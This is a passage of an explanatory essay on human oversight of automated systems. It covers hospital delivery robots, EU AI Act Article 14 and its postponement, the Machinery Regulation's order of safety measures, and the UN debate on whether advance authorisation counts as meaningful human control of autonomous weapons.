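The hospital should also rehearse worst-case conditions. Suppose a lift fails and 20 robots ask for help at the same moment. If one porter answers them at 30 seconds each, the last robot waits nine and a half minutes, possibly in front of a fire door. A rehearsal might show that the robots need a rule for this situation even though it arises only a few times a year. The rehearsal should include a lost wireless connection, when nobody can answer the robots, and should take place on a shift with normal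 staffing.

### What European law and machine-safety standards require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The current text of its article on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

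The article allows two types of oversight measure, and a system can have "either one or both". The provider builds the first type into the system before selling it, where this is technically feasible. The provider must also identify the second type before the sale, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, carries it out. For a hospital robot, a stop button would be a built-in measure, and having a trained porter on each shift would be a measure for the hospital to carry out.

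This division resembles the one between a priori and a posteriori inclusion, but it concerns who implements a measure, not when people give their input. An engineer builds the stop button in advance so that a nurse can use it later. Article 14 also requires systems to enable the people in charge of oversight, where appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
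- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

A robot that nobody could override would therefore be unlikely to comply, even if its makers had carefully included everyone's preferences beforehand. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces a passage from the act's introductory text that calls, where appropriate, for constraints that the system itself cannot override and for a system that responds to its human operator.

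For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where this would be disproportionate under the law.

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them:

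| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a list of products that the act's main high-risk requirements don't cover directly. A delivery robot probably counts as machinery, in which case Article 14 will not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

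Until then, manufacturers can show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI by using the AI Act's harmonised standards, official technical standards that give a company a presumption of compliance. This is of little help so far because, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. The rest were still in development after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

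The European Union's Machinery Regulation is more definite than Article 14 about which measures come first. Manufacturers must take three steps "in the order given": design hazards out of the machine or reduce them as far as possible, add protective measures against the remaining risks, and tell users about any risks still left and the training they need. Fabrico's *Machinery Risk Assessment* describes the same order in ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026) lists a draft revision, whose public consultation closed in September.

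If a robot could hit a patient, the manufacturer should first make it light and slow, then add a sensor that stops it before contact, and only then warn staff to keep the corridor clear. The manufacturer can't skip a feasible design change just because a nurse could press the stop button. Article 14 sets no order between built-in measures and those for the deployer. But it describes oversight as particularly important for risks that persist despite the act's other requirements, so there too oversight supplements safe design.

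The measures come in this order because a slow robot protects people even when everyone nearby is distracted, while a warning works only if someone remembers it. But the order applies to health and safety, and offers little guidance on matters such as which ward should get its delivery first, where design cannot remove the disagreement.

The Machinery Regulation also limits later changes to a machine. A machine that learns must stay within the task and the space its makers defined, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. A hospital that turned its porters' answers into new rules could presumably let the robot learn which lift staff prefer, but not let it learn to ignore a proximity alarm because staff usually tell it to.

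The regulation's ergonomic principles include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This counts against designs that, like Uber's test car, depend on someone watching a machine for hours in case it fails.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that Article 14 oversimplifies human involvement by not distinguishing between people who can only stop a process and those who can shape it. The criticism seems fair. A system that only lets its overseer accept or reject one recommendation might meet the article's requirements, and so might one that lets the overseer work through a problem over several rounds. The article's broad wording lets companies suit the oversight to the system, but it leaves open how a regulator would tell weak oversight from strong.

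### Can a choice made in advance count as control?

Engineers who set a robot's speed limit influence what it does in a corridor months later, but people disagree about whether this gives the engineers control over the later decision. The disagreement matters most for weapons, which governments have been discussing in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the group of government experts in charge of the talks, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

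The draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint. Delegations interpreted control differently. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said that the term should not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also referred to functions, such as navigation and self-protection, that a weapon performs within limits a person has authorised beforehand. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, another delegation thought states should prohibit both unpredictable systems and systems that don't allow meaningful human control.

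These two positions are partly compatible, because control can be meaningful without being constant. They differ mainly on how closely an earlier authorisation has to determine what happens later.

One argument for counting choices made in advance as human input is that the people who make them have time to think. Engineers can spend weeks testing a rule and consulting others, while someone on duty may have a few seconds. The driver of the Uber test car had access to the controls, but the warning came too late to act on. A written rule can also have a named author, who can explain it and answer for it.

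The opposing argument is that people who write a rule decide about a type of situation without seeing the particular case. For example, a ward sister who bars the robot from ward 6 between two and four has not decided that a patient there should go without urgent insulin at three. Chiodo and colleagues use "human in the loop" only for people's part in a running system, though they don't argue that earlier choices are unimportant.

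Responsibility is another difficulty. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva talks, told Reuters that some states fear nobody will be accountable and want new rules, because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Russia, the United States and others think existing law is enough. Having a person present doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Chiodo and colleagues cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, which can allow the faulty system to stay in use.

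The talks have not settled the matter. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states agreed on a text in September 2026. A conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and discussions will continue until 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations.

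Both sides are partly right, because some choices made in advance determine later decisions more than others. Someone who paints a corridor black on the robot's map knows exactly which trips this will change. Someone who rates recordings of the robot's driving influences its later decisions but has hardly any control over them. A choice also gives more control if its author, or someone else with the authority, can withdraw it when circumstances change.

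A hospital could measure the difference by asking the people who wrote a rule what they would have decided in a sample of the cases where the robot later applied it, without telling them what the robot did. If they agree with the robot in 99 cases out of 100, the rule carries out their decisions fairly well, but if they agree in only 70, someone on duty should be making more of those decisions.
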